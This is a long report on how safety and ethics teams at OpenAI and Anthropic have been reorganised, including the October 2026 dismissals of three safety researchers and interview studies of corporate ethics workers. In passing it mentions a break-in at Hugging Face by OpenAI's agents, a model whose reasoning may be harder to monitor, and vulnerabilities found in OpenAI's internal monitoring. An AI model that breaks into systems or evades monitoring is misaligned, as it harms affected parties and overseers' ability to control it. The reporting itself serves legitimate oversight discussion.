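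When separate teams study separate risks, nobody may examine those risks in combination. For example, the cybersecurity staff might find that a model can steal passwords, but only when a person tells it which computers to attack. The staff who study self-improvement might find that it can plan long experiments, but only with more computing power than it is allowed. Each group might consider its own result tolerable, but someone who saw both would ask whether the model could plan a theft of computing power and then use it. Jain can ask that question if both reports reach her together and she has time to compare them. A team with specialists in both subjects would be more likely to ask it as part of its normal work.

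By then OpenAI had also lost several people who might have kept an overall view. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the departures of Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Agarwal had led the Safety Advisory Group after the 2025 restructuring. Their successors were learning their jobs while the reporting lines changed.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

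On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. They were accused of sharing confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). In its first statement, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

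Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Balesni worked on keeping models monitorable, so that people can follow what a model is doing and why. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

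Monitorability was already a sensitive subject at OpenAI. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and a supervisor can read this text for signs of a harmful plan. In July 2025 all three had co-written a paper arguing that reading this text can help detect risks but may not remain possible. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported concerns that a technique in Astra, OpenAI's newest model, could make the model harder to monitor. A week later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how the technique would affect oversight, and noted that the company had acknowledged Astra would be less monitorable. It also asked whether OpenAI had refused METR any information about the agents' break-in, and why it had provided data for only a limited period.

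In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three researchers denied leaking the concerns about Astra or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and CNBC. They wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". They said Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

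Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her because she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

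OpenAI answered on 9 October that the three researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust". A research leader praised their work in an internal memo and wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. A spokesperson told TechCrunch about a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not say which information the researchers had mishandled, and did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken.

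On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

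The accounts of Korbak's case may both be true. His job could have required him to talk to METR, and he could still have used a channel or shared a document that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI can reasonably object to disappearing messages, because it cannot check afterwards what its employees told an outsider, but the messages don't show that anyone shared a secret. Wang's case seems to concern something different, and if her description is complete, firing her was a severe response to a mistake she had reported herself.

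The timing somewhat supports the suspicion of retaliation. CNBC reported that all three had posted on X in September about safety or about slowing the development of the most advanced models. Blumenthal's office had linked to one of Korbak's posts in the footnotes to its questions. But OpenAI would also naturally have investigated a leak about Astra in those same weeks. As with Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google, judging the case fairly would require seeing the messages and knowing what OpenAI does when employees who are not critics use Signal or keep access to an inbox.

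The dismissals could make safety work harder even if OpenAI was right about the rules. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks. METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it examined. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the system in use, but METR had not checked this. Outside testers can find such problems only if somebody inside explains how the system works. An employee who doesn't know why Korbak lost his job may tell testers less than the rules permit.

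OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' main requests, which were to place outside safety auditors within the company, keep advanced models possible to monitor and continue open discussion with other safety researchers. By 23 October it was completing contracts with outside assessors, but it had given no date and had still not publicly described the misconduct.

### How well do the explanations fit?

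The explanation that teams closed because their leaders left fits the two closures of 2024 best. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in the month its leaders left, and AGI Readiness when Brundage resigned. But a company can replace a leader without closing a team, as OpenAI did twice at Preparedness. Leike's complaint also suggests that his departure was partly a result of how the company treated safety work, not only a cause of the closure. The explanation fits Mission Alignment and the July 2026 merger badly, since Achiam stayed for several months after the team closed and Heidecke left after the reorganisation.

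Commercial pressure would explain why a safety team failed to get computing power that other teams could use to build products, and why OpenAI shortened its tests. The planned sale of shares may also have encouraged managers to simplify the company in 2026. But commercial pressure does not explain the end of Mission Alignment well. OpenAI saved no salaries by transferring seven people, and nothing in Platformer's description suggests that they could have delayed a product. Commercial pressure also does not easily explain why the company created so many safety bodies, though a sceptic could answer that announcing a team is much easier than giving it what it was promised.

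Rapid growth is part of Chen's explanation, and it fits the changes of 2025 and 2026. A company that releases models more often needs more tests, and biological viruses and malware require different specialists, so it would be sensible to give each subject its own leader. Growth is a much weaker explanation for why OpenAI ended a four-year research programme after ten months. It should have made a fixed amount of computing power easier to provide, since that amount was becoming a smaller share of the total. The questions that AGI Readiness studied were also becoming more urgent as the models improved.

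OpenAI's managers may sincerely believe that safety works best inside model development. The merger under Glaese fits that belief, and many engineers would agree that it is better to correct a model during training than afterwards. But the belief cannot explain the closure of AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment, whose work was mostly about institutions and the company's purpose. Working beside the people who train a model doesn't help a policy adviser find out whether governments are ready for it. The belief is also a weak reason for breaking up Superalignment, which was already a research team and was co-led by the company's chief scientist.

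The most plausible account combines these causes. OpenAI built several teams around particular people, which made the teams easy to close when those people left or changed jobs. Faster releases then gave the company a practical reason to move the remaining safety staff closer to the developers, while competition made it harder to give them time and computing power. Managers could have made all these decisions in good faith and still left safety staff with less independence.

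None of the four explanations accounts well for the October dismissals, which removed three people but left the structure unchanged. The dismissals involved a dispute about who may share information with outsiders, which makes them more like the events at Google in 2020 and 2021 than like OpenAI's other changes. They are still relevant to the merger. Safety staff who work inside model development learn more of the company's secrets, so it matters more what they may tell an outside auditor. The three researchers and OpenAI disagree about what staff may tell auditors.

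## Where do ethics and societal-impacts staff stand at Anthropic and OpenAI?

Anthropic has a small team of researchers who study how its AI affects society. In March 2026 the company moved the team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, under one of its founders. OpenAI had one dedicated ethicist, who left in July 2026. It also has a group of economists, and at least two employees reportedly resigned because the company had become reluctant to publish the group's unwelcome findings. Much of what these people study, such as discrimination and lost jobs, is part of AI ethics.

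### A social-science team at a safety company

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it did not take safety seriously enough. One of them, Jack Clark, had been OpenAI's policy director. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025) reports that Clark recruited Deep Ganguli, then research director of an AI institute at Stanford, to help ensure that AI "interacts positively with people". Ganguli worked alone at first, when Anthropic was only a research laboratory. Esin Durmus joined him in February 2023, a month before the company launched Claude. By December 2025, the societal-impacts team had nine members, in a company of more than 2,000.

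A safety team usually tries to prevent direct harm, such as a fraudster using a chatbot to write scam messages. The societal-impacts team asks broader questions. For example, if thousands of students use Claude to write essays, a researcher on this team might want to know whether they are still learning to write. Ganguli describes his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise.

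The team mostly chooses its own projects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once messaged Ganguli to suggest that someone study the economic effects of AI, without realising that the team was already discussing how to do it. The work became the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude in different places and jobs. Ganguli did not speak to Amodei regularly, but he met monthly with Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and they often discussed how the research could have more effect on Anthropic's products. Most of the team wanted the company to use its findings more.

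Durmus told Field that the team worked especially closely with the alignment, policy and safeguards teams. In late 2024, for example, it helped Anthropic's safety staff test how people could misuse Claude in elections. The societal-impacts researchers built the testing software and periodically analysed the results, which the safety staff used to decide what to work on first. The two groups sat a couple of rows of desks apart and shared a chat channel for concerns. Alex Tamkin, one of the societal-impacts team's earliest members, moved to alignment in 2025.

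The election project is a good example of ethics and safety staff working together without a merger, but the safety staff set the priorities, so a sceptic could say that the societal-impacts team was providing a service. The team's work on how people use Claude is a better example of cooperation because the team chose the question.

### How Anthropic studies conversations without reading them

The team had tested Claude before its launch but did not know what customers were doing with it afterward. To find out without having employees read private conversations, the team consulted engineers and civil-society groups, and Miles McCain then built a system called Clio.

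Clio uses Claude to summarise each conversation, leaving out details that could identify the user. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title, such as "solving maths problems". Clio discards groups that contain too few people. An analyst can see that many users want help interpreting their dreams, but not who they are or what they dreamed.

The paper that introduced Clio in December 2024 analysed a million conversations. The most common use was developing web and mobile apps, at just over 10%. When the researchers tested Clio on invented conversations with known subjects, it recovered the mix of subjects with about 94% accuracy.

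McCain and Tamkin then worked with the safeguards team to look for misuse that Anthropic's existing filters had missed. They found a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam meant to rank highly in search engines. A single request for a page full of keywords looks harmless, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time may let it through. Clio groups thousands of similar requests together, which makes the pattern visible.

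This research led Anthropic to improve its detection of coordinated misuse and make Clio an important part of its safety monitoring, McCain told Field. Ethics-minded researchers had designed Clio to understand society, and they went on using it for their own studies. Both groups influenced the result and kept their own aims, which fits the definition of cooperation well.

Clio can't show what people do after they close the chat. If a woman asks Claude whether to leave her job, the researchers can count the question but don't know whether she resigned or regretted her decision. McCain called this a "really important limitation". The team therefore wanted to do more surveys and interviews, especially about people who use Claude for emotional support.

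Its largest attempt so far is the survey of the hopes and fears of 81,000 users in 159 countries. The sample is large enough to compare countries and languages, but it includes only existing users who accepted an invitation. People who had lost a job to an AI system and never used Claude could not answer. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, illustrates the survey with a lawyer in India who began to read *Hamlet* and a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother. Such examples are natural in a foreword about the benefits of AI, but the researchers do not control which of their findings the company repeats.

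### Discrimination and the public's rules for Claude

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Ganguli and colleagues tested whether a person's age, gender or race would affect Claude's decisions about them. They used a language model to write 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant someone a loan, then varied only those three traits to produce 9,450 questions. If Claude was less likely to approve a loan for a man of 80 than for an otherwise identical man of 30, the difference could only be due to age.

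Without special instructions, Claude 2 was more favourable to women and non-white people than to white men, and less favourable to people over 60. The differences became much smaller when the researchers added a sentence to the question, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Anthropic's customers could use this simple remedy immediately, and the researchers released their questions so that others could test other models. It is less clear whether the findings changed how Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic has replaced Claude 2 many times since, so the results are not a guide to how Claude behaves today.

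An experiment the same year had a clearer effect on policy. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. The societal-impacts team and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The team compared these rules with Anthropic's own, and the company chose some suggestions to adopt. According to its 2024 description of Claude 3, one of these was a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. Saffron Huang, who co-founded the nonprofit, later joined the team.

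### What changed with the Anthropic Institute

The Institute started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. If the societal-impacts team still had nine members, they made up nearly a third of the staff. The economists who joined them track AI's effects on jobs. The Frontier Red Team does very different work. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it had recently used Claude to search the Firefox browser's code for security flaws, then tested whether the model could find ways to exploit them.

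The Institute's stated purpose is to tell the public what Anthropic learns as it builds its models and to help outsiders deal with the risks. Anthropic also promised to talk with workers who might lose their jobs and to let what it heard influence its research and decisions. Clark took the new title of head of public benefit.

This moved the team closer to public communication but kept it out of the department that lobbies governments. Anthropic expanded its public policy team at the same time and put it under a different leader, Sarah Heck. That team promotes positions the company has already taken, such as those on export controls. The separation gives the researchers some protection. If they found that Claude was eliminating jobs faster than expected, they would not have to report it to someone who was arguing against a new labour law. But both groups deal with governments and the public,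 and Clark has spent much of his career in policy, so the separation may be less strict in practice.

There are also signs that the Institute's economic research is being linked to model development. Anthropic hired the economist Zoë Hitzig to connect the research to the training of models. She had worked on similar questions at OpenAI and resigned over its experiments with advertising in ChatGPT, according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?*. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Peter McCrory, the chief economist, said his team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. He did not know whether this was possible. Anthropic sells AI to employers and could lose money by steering it this way,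 so a decision to do so on the economists' advice would be strong evidence of their influence.

In May the Institute published its research agenda, *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*. The questions assigned mainly to the societal-impacts team include whether people think less critically when they rely on AI, and whether people who consult the same few models begin to believe and write the same things. Anthropic (2026) stated in the agenda that the Institute would shape the company's decisions, and gave two kinds of example: sharing data that the company would otherwise have kept to itself, as it does with the Economic Index, and releasing technology differently because of research on cyberattacks. Both would be real influence, but only the second affects how Anthropic releases its models, and it comes from the safety side of the Institute.

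Anthropic also expects the Institute's work to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees can appoint members of the company's board. This could help a team whose leader did not speak regularly to the chief executive. If the Institute could send findings to the trustees without a manager's approval, a finding that managers disliked might still reach people with some power over those managers.

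The societal-impacts team's current place at Anthropic is less certain than the announcement suggests. In November 2026, Anthropic emphasised using the research to improve Claude on its *Societal Impacts* page and did not mention the Institute there, but it linked to the Institute from its *Economics* page. The company may simply have written the two pages differently, or it may have moved the team closer to the model developers, as many team members wanted in 2025.

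### OpenAI's only ethicist

OpenAI hired Chloé Bakalar as its AI ethics lead in August 2025. She had spent six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist and led programmes to apply ethical principles to Facebook and Instagram. At OpenAI she worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and whether machines could be conscious, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. She left in July 2026, and neither she nor the company announced it. A person familiar with her role said she had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and nobody had replaced her.

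OpenAI replied that ethics does not belong to "one owner or team" and that several research teams consider it as they build models. Bakalar had said at a conference not long before that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that an AI developer should never have just one person as its moral centre.

Her remark only partly supports OpenAI's position. She was arguing that colleagues should not leave ethics to her, not that a company needs no specialist. Embedded staff can handle many problems better than a central ethicist. For example, a researcher who trains a model to respond to distressed users will notice that it flatters them. But questions that don't belong to any one product are easy to neglect. If a chatbot tells users it is afraid of being switched off, the training team might treat this as a mistake in tone and the legal team as a risk of complaints. Bakalar's job included asking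 what the company should do if the statement might be true.

She declined to comment, and no public account gives her reason for leaving, so her departure does not show that OpenAI rejected her advice. She left around the time that OpenAI reorganised its safety teams and several other senior staff departed. Even if she had stayed, one person could hardly have represented a whole tradition in such a large company.

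### OpenAI's economists

Fortune reported that when OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in 2024, it moved the team's economic researchers to Ronnie Chatterji, its new chief economist. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for his skill at managing political damage. This moved the economists from a team that assessed the company's readiness to a department that defends its interests. Google made a similar move with its responsibility team two years later.

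In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as evidence on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had left over this, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who had helped write a study of how people use ChatGPT. He wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the group was effectively becoming the company's advocacy arm. He now works at METR, the nonprofit that later examined the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

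WIRED reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees the company should not avoid difficult subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it has to take responsibility for the results and should build solutions as well as publish research. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's economists do rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption.

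Kwon's argument is reasonable for a problem that OpenAI can solve. If researchers find that ChatGPT gives bad advice about medicines, it makes sense to correct the model and publish both the finding and the correction. But no software update will solve job losses, and governments and workers need the evidence before anyone has a solution so that they can prepare. A rule that favours research with solutions would hold back such findings, even if nobody intended to suppress them.

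Chatterji's group published an estimate that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. One favourable result doesn't prove that the company chose only favourable ones. Proving that would require comparing the published studies with those that managers rejected or researchers never started. Chatterji was still hiring for the group in August 2026, according to *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026).

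### How free are these teams to publish?

Ganguli told Field that executives had supported his team throughout his four years at Anthropic. When he recruited Huang and another researcher, both worried that they would have less freedom there than at a university to publish results that embarrassed AI companies. He told them that, in his experience so far, they could publish such results at Anthropic.

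He had some evidence. The team published its finding that Anthropic's filters had missed the spam network, and reported that people were using Claude to write pornographic stories. After Tamkin had moved to alignment, he and Judy Hanwen Shen published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The assisted group scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. This result was more awkward for Anthropic commercially, because the company earns a great deal from programmers who use Claude.

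OpenAI has also published bad news. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It announced the figure together with improvements to the model's responses. Anthropic's report on spam likewise described a weakness that the company was correcting. Both companies seem to find it easier to admit a problem when they can also announce a remedy, though the study of programmers is an exception.

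Most of the evidence that the team at Anthropic works freely comes from the company itself. Field interviewed members of the team, but press officers stayed with her throughout the visit and did not let her see where the researchers work. An employee who had lost an argument over a paper would have been unlikely to say so in front of a press officer. Anthropic also has to approve the team's research before publication, as OpenAI and Google do with their own researchers' work. Team members said they had not yet had a tangible reason to worry, which may mean that executives are unusually tolerant or that the team has not yet produced a result executives could not accept.

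Anthropic's reputation depends on taking the risks of AI seriously, so the company may also benefit from a report that AI could be dangerous or transform the labour market, even if the report alarms readers. Publishing evidence that Claude makes lonely users lonelier would be a harder test for the company, as would publishing research on discrimination now that the Trump administration has barred the federal government from buying what it calls "woke AI". Field noted that Amodei had already felt obliged to stress publicly how much Anthropic agreed with parts of the administration's policy.

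Former OpenAI employees describe different kinds of restriction. Brundage wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. Such reviews can discourage research even when no one rejects a conclusion, because a researcher who expects six months of comments may choose an easier subject. Cunningham's complaint was more serious because it was about which conclusions the company wanted.

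Outside researchers could test these accounts better if they could study the same data and publish without the company's consent. Anthropic has run a pilot that gave some researchers aggregate figures on how people use Claude. They could use the figures to check a published claim or notice something the company had not mentioned, but Anthropic decided which figures they received.

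## What do interviews with ethics workers show about how such teams gain or lose influence?

Interview studies published since 2019 report that ethics workers in technology companies mostly have to rely on persuasion, because they can point out a problem but somebody else usually decides whether to fix it. They gain influence when a regulator, a release rule or a senior executive backs them. They lose it when a launch date is close, or when colleagues they had won over move to other jobs. Many studies provide strong evidence about launch dates, but the evidence about reorganisations is much more limited.

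### How a policy can exist without changing anything

Sociologists call it decoupling between policy and practice when an organization announces a policy but its staff don't follow it. For example, a head teacher might announce an extra lesson each week for every child who struggles with reading, but not notice that the teachers use the time to catch up on other subjects, because she isn't in the classrooms. Sociologists also use the word when people follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose, for example if the teachers gave every lesson but nobody checked whether the children read any better.

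*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar school example and applies the idea to AI. A company might publish a principle of fairness and never test its models for bias. Or its engineers might test every model and launch them all regardless of the test results. Ali and colleagues expect the second gap, between practice and outcomes, to be more common in AI ethics. A company that openly ignores its policy looks dishonest, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a fairness test made a product fairer.

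Decoupling doesn't require bad faith. The head teacher may sincerely want the children to read, and an executive may want fair products but reward employees only for speed. According to organisational research cited by Ali and colleagues, companies in this position tend to isolate the activity from their main work and reform it repeatedly. That would fit companies that keep rearranging their ethics teams, though the theory can't show why any particular company did so.

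### Whom the researchers interviewed

Four studies provide most of the detail. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied employees responsible for ethics across a company, whom they call "ethics owners". In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked which organisational structures help or hinder responsible-AI work. Ali and colleagues looked for the obstacles ethics workers face, and Ahlawat and colleagues asked whether new ethics procedures change products.

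| Study | People interviewed | Where they worked | Missing from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Well-known companies with over 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California | Small companies |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, in late 2019 | 19 organisations on four continents, though 21 of the people were in the United States | People who only did research |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, including four machine-learning staff with no ethics role | Technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more | Many people who declined because of confidentiality agreements |
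| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26, from February to July 2023 | Eight technology companies, all interviewees in the United States | Legal and policy staff, and researchers who did no product work |

None of the four studies used a random sample. The researchers found people through their own contacts, professional networks and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and four interviewees refused to be recorded. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Contented employees may see no reason to talk to a researcher, and those with the worst experiences may have signed nondisclosure agreements.

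The studies also leave out company names to protect the people interviewed, so readers can't check a story against other evidence or tell whether two studies include people from the same company. If two studies do, some of their agreement would come from counting one workplace twice.

Some of the researchers worked in the industry. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* has four authors, including Andrew Smart of Google Research, but the lead author, from Stanford, did all the interviews. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* also has four authors, who worked at Accenture, Spotify or the nonprofit Partnership on AI. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, later led Twitter's ethics team. Researchers who work in the industry know whom to interview and may go easier on employers, but both papers report unflattering findings about the companies.

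### Launches come first

Most of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed found their coworkers friendly, and engineers said they would be happy to help. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened to delay a launch, because product managers controlled the time and money that ethics work needed. One interviewee said nobody was hostile, but teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this". If an ethics worker asked for a new dataset because the old one contained too few elderly people, for example, the manager would have to pay for it out of the project's budget.

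A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, since each product team had its own standards. He also said ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company's algorithms for racial bias. The researchers then asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one had. Six acquaintances are far too few to represent the industry, but their answers suggest that asking only a team's members may give a misleading picture of its influence.

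Formal procedures don't remove the pressure on ethics workers. An applied scientist whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. When the scientist joined a major product launch with three months to go, the company told them, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

Ethics workers who join a project late can often offer only a quick fix. One company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues hurriedly introduced a company-wide list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems. Several people told Ali and colleagues that consultations early in a project had gone well because their suggestions could still shape the product.

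The best-supported finding is that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025, and found reports of this in more than 120 of them. The count includes some of the four studies above, and it measures how often researchers heard the complaint, not how much work companies neglected. Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft. Even so, a few disgruntled employees are unlikely to explain a complaint that appears in so many separate projects.

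### Harm that didn't happen is hard to count

Technology companies reward employees for improving numbers such as revenue or the time people spend in an app. An ethics worker who prevents a scandal has no comparable number to show, because the complaints and lawsuits never arrive. Most of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said the lack of suitable measures was one of their biggest problems. Eleven did responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, and some of them had trouble explaining that work in their performance reviews.

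James (not his real name), a doctoral student interviewed by Ali and colleagues, had interned at a company that made money by keeping people engaged. His team wanted the company to slow down some features that might cause harm, but it had to prove that leaving them alone would cost more money than slowing them down. James never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before. Engineers also asked ethics workers for a score their models had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, although neither the law nor research had settled how much difference between groups was acceptable.

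Better measurements may help less than ethics workers hope. One team studied by Ahlawat and colleagues got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to compare product versions. A member said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Measuring a problem takes a product team little effort, but fixing it may mean removing a popular feature. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics workers had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them.

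### Minimum viable ethics

Ahlawat and colleagues call the ethics work that succeeds in software companies "minimum viable ethics". The term adapts "minimum viable product", the basic version that these companies often release first, which does just enough to be useful. Ethics workers get a concern accepted by presenting it as a legal requirement, a product defect or a way to limit a public crisis. The concern then fits a goal that managers already have, so nobody needs to argue about values.

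Legal arguments were the most effective. One interviewee explained that if a single lawyer says a regulation requires something, that overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. Arguments about product quality can also work. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. In a crisis, companies briefly give ethics workers more control, and the results can last. One engineer's method for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content, developed during a tense period such as an election, led to a larger project.

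The approach leaves out concerns that are neither illegal nor bad for business. A product manager who worked mainly on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a change carried no legal risk and made the product perform worse, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. Work on problems that affect few people is also hard to justify. An engineer who wanted to promote better local content about civic life met resistance because there was too little of it to help the product team meet its main goals. Another interviewee's team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the company moved it to legal compliance. The interviewee felt the team was now doing the right thing for the company and not for the people who would use its products.

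A company can even cause harm by treating an ethical question as a defect. If a chatbot sometimes insults gay people, stopping it from discussing them at all may be the quickest way to reduce complaints. But the chatbot could then no longer give a gay teenager useful answers about being gay. One of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed warned about this kind of erasure.

Minimum viable ethics still does some good. A language model that invents fewer facts is better for its users as well as easier to sell, and an ethics worker who insisted on discussing justice might have achieved nothing. Some interviewees also agreed with the arrangement, because they thought their job was to provide accurate information and that product managers should make the final decision. So the narrow scope comes partly from the workers' own view of their role, although having little power may have led them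 to want less of it.

Metcalf and colleagues interviewed ethics workers in an industry that tends to assume that its most talented people can judge any problem, that technology can solve it, and that the market will reward the best solution. Ethics workers have to question these beliefs while using them to win support. In a statement about the research, Metcalf and colleagues warned that ethics was "at risk of being absorbed within" these beliefs. Product managers can cause this even without a merger with safety staff, by approving the proposals that suit them. The warning is an interpretation of 17 interviews and fieldwork, but later interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues fit it well.

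### Why reorganisations hurt people who rely on persuasion

James had three different bosses during his three-month internship. He told Ali and colleagues that he couldn't access knowledge that would have helped him do his job and avoid repeating earlier projects. He thought the company treated its structure like a website, making a small change whenever managers believed it might improve the numbers. Frequent reorganisation is common in companies that develop software in short cycles and want to move people quickly to new tasks. Product teams found it stressful too.

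Ethics workers have a particular reason to fear reorganizations, because their influence can depend on informal agreements with individual managers. Suppose an ethics worker spends months getting to know the manager of a photo app team. She learns that the team has hardly any pictures of older people, and he promises to collect some before the autumn release. In August the company moves him to another product. His successor has the same deadline, has never heard of the promise, and isn't required to keep it. A privacy reviewer who must approve the release would also lose a familiar colleague, but the new manager would still need her approval.

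There is good evidence that ethics teams generally depend on relationships. To resolve a conflict, the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed often needed a network of colleagues who trusted them. A researcher on one team told Ahlawat and colleagues that the team relied on "folk knowledge" to find out which systems it should examine and which it couldn't yet. Other interviewees described models that nobody fully understood any more because the original developers had left. Companies that keep such poor records can lose information as well as goodwill when they move people.

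There is much less evidence that reorganisations do this damage. Several people told Ali and colleagues that reorganisations were frequent, but they quote only James at length about the effects, and as an intern he had little time to build relationships anyway. In their summary, they state as a finding that frequent reorganisations make relationships hard to maintain, but where they present the evidence, they write only that James's experience "could" also mean that such relationships were disrupted. Reorganisations might also help, by removing an obstructive manager or moving a sympathetic one to a team that had never consulted an ethicist. None of the four studies compared a team's influence before and after a reorganisation.

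Influence that depends on personal relationships also disappears when the ethics worker leaves. A man who had started AI ethics work at one company told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have to tell the team to stop, with nothing to protect him. Many interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Some people left their organisations within about a year of speaking to Rakova and colleagues, and several people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off. One company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work.

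### What gives a team lasting influence

Some ethics teams have replaced reliance on personal goodwill with formal rules. Ahlawat and colleagues heard that at one company, product teams could at first choose whether to go through an ethics review, and ethics staff had to keep "banging on virtual doors" to get them to take part. With support from senior leaders, the review later became compulsory. By then the ethics staff knew which questions were useful, and the product teams were used to answering them. Ethics workers elsewhere tried sharing formal targets with product teams, so that managers who ignored the ethics work would miss one of their own goals.

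Rakova and colleagues found arrangements such as review boards, a route for taking concerns to management and ways to hold teams to their commitments in a minority of organisations. Some companies created full-time teams only after volunteers had found possible bias in models about to go into use. But new structures could also hinder the work, for example when a company rewarded complicated technical solutions even though a simple one was needed.

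Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted employees and oversight committees to have a veto over systems that no other consideration could override. This would let them decide whether a system should be built at all, a question that minimum viable ethics tends to leave out. The people proposing this already cared about responsible AI, and the workshop couldn't test how a company would behave if one committee could cancel its most profitable product.

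Procedures have become more common since these early interviews. Deng and colleagues' review found that studies published before about 2023 mostly described improvised work by individual enthusiasts, while later ones more often described specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and standard records. Part of this change could come from the samples, since different studies interviewed different people. One study in the review avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Recent studies still describe much smaller staffs for responsible AI than for building models.

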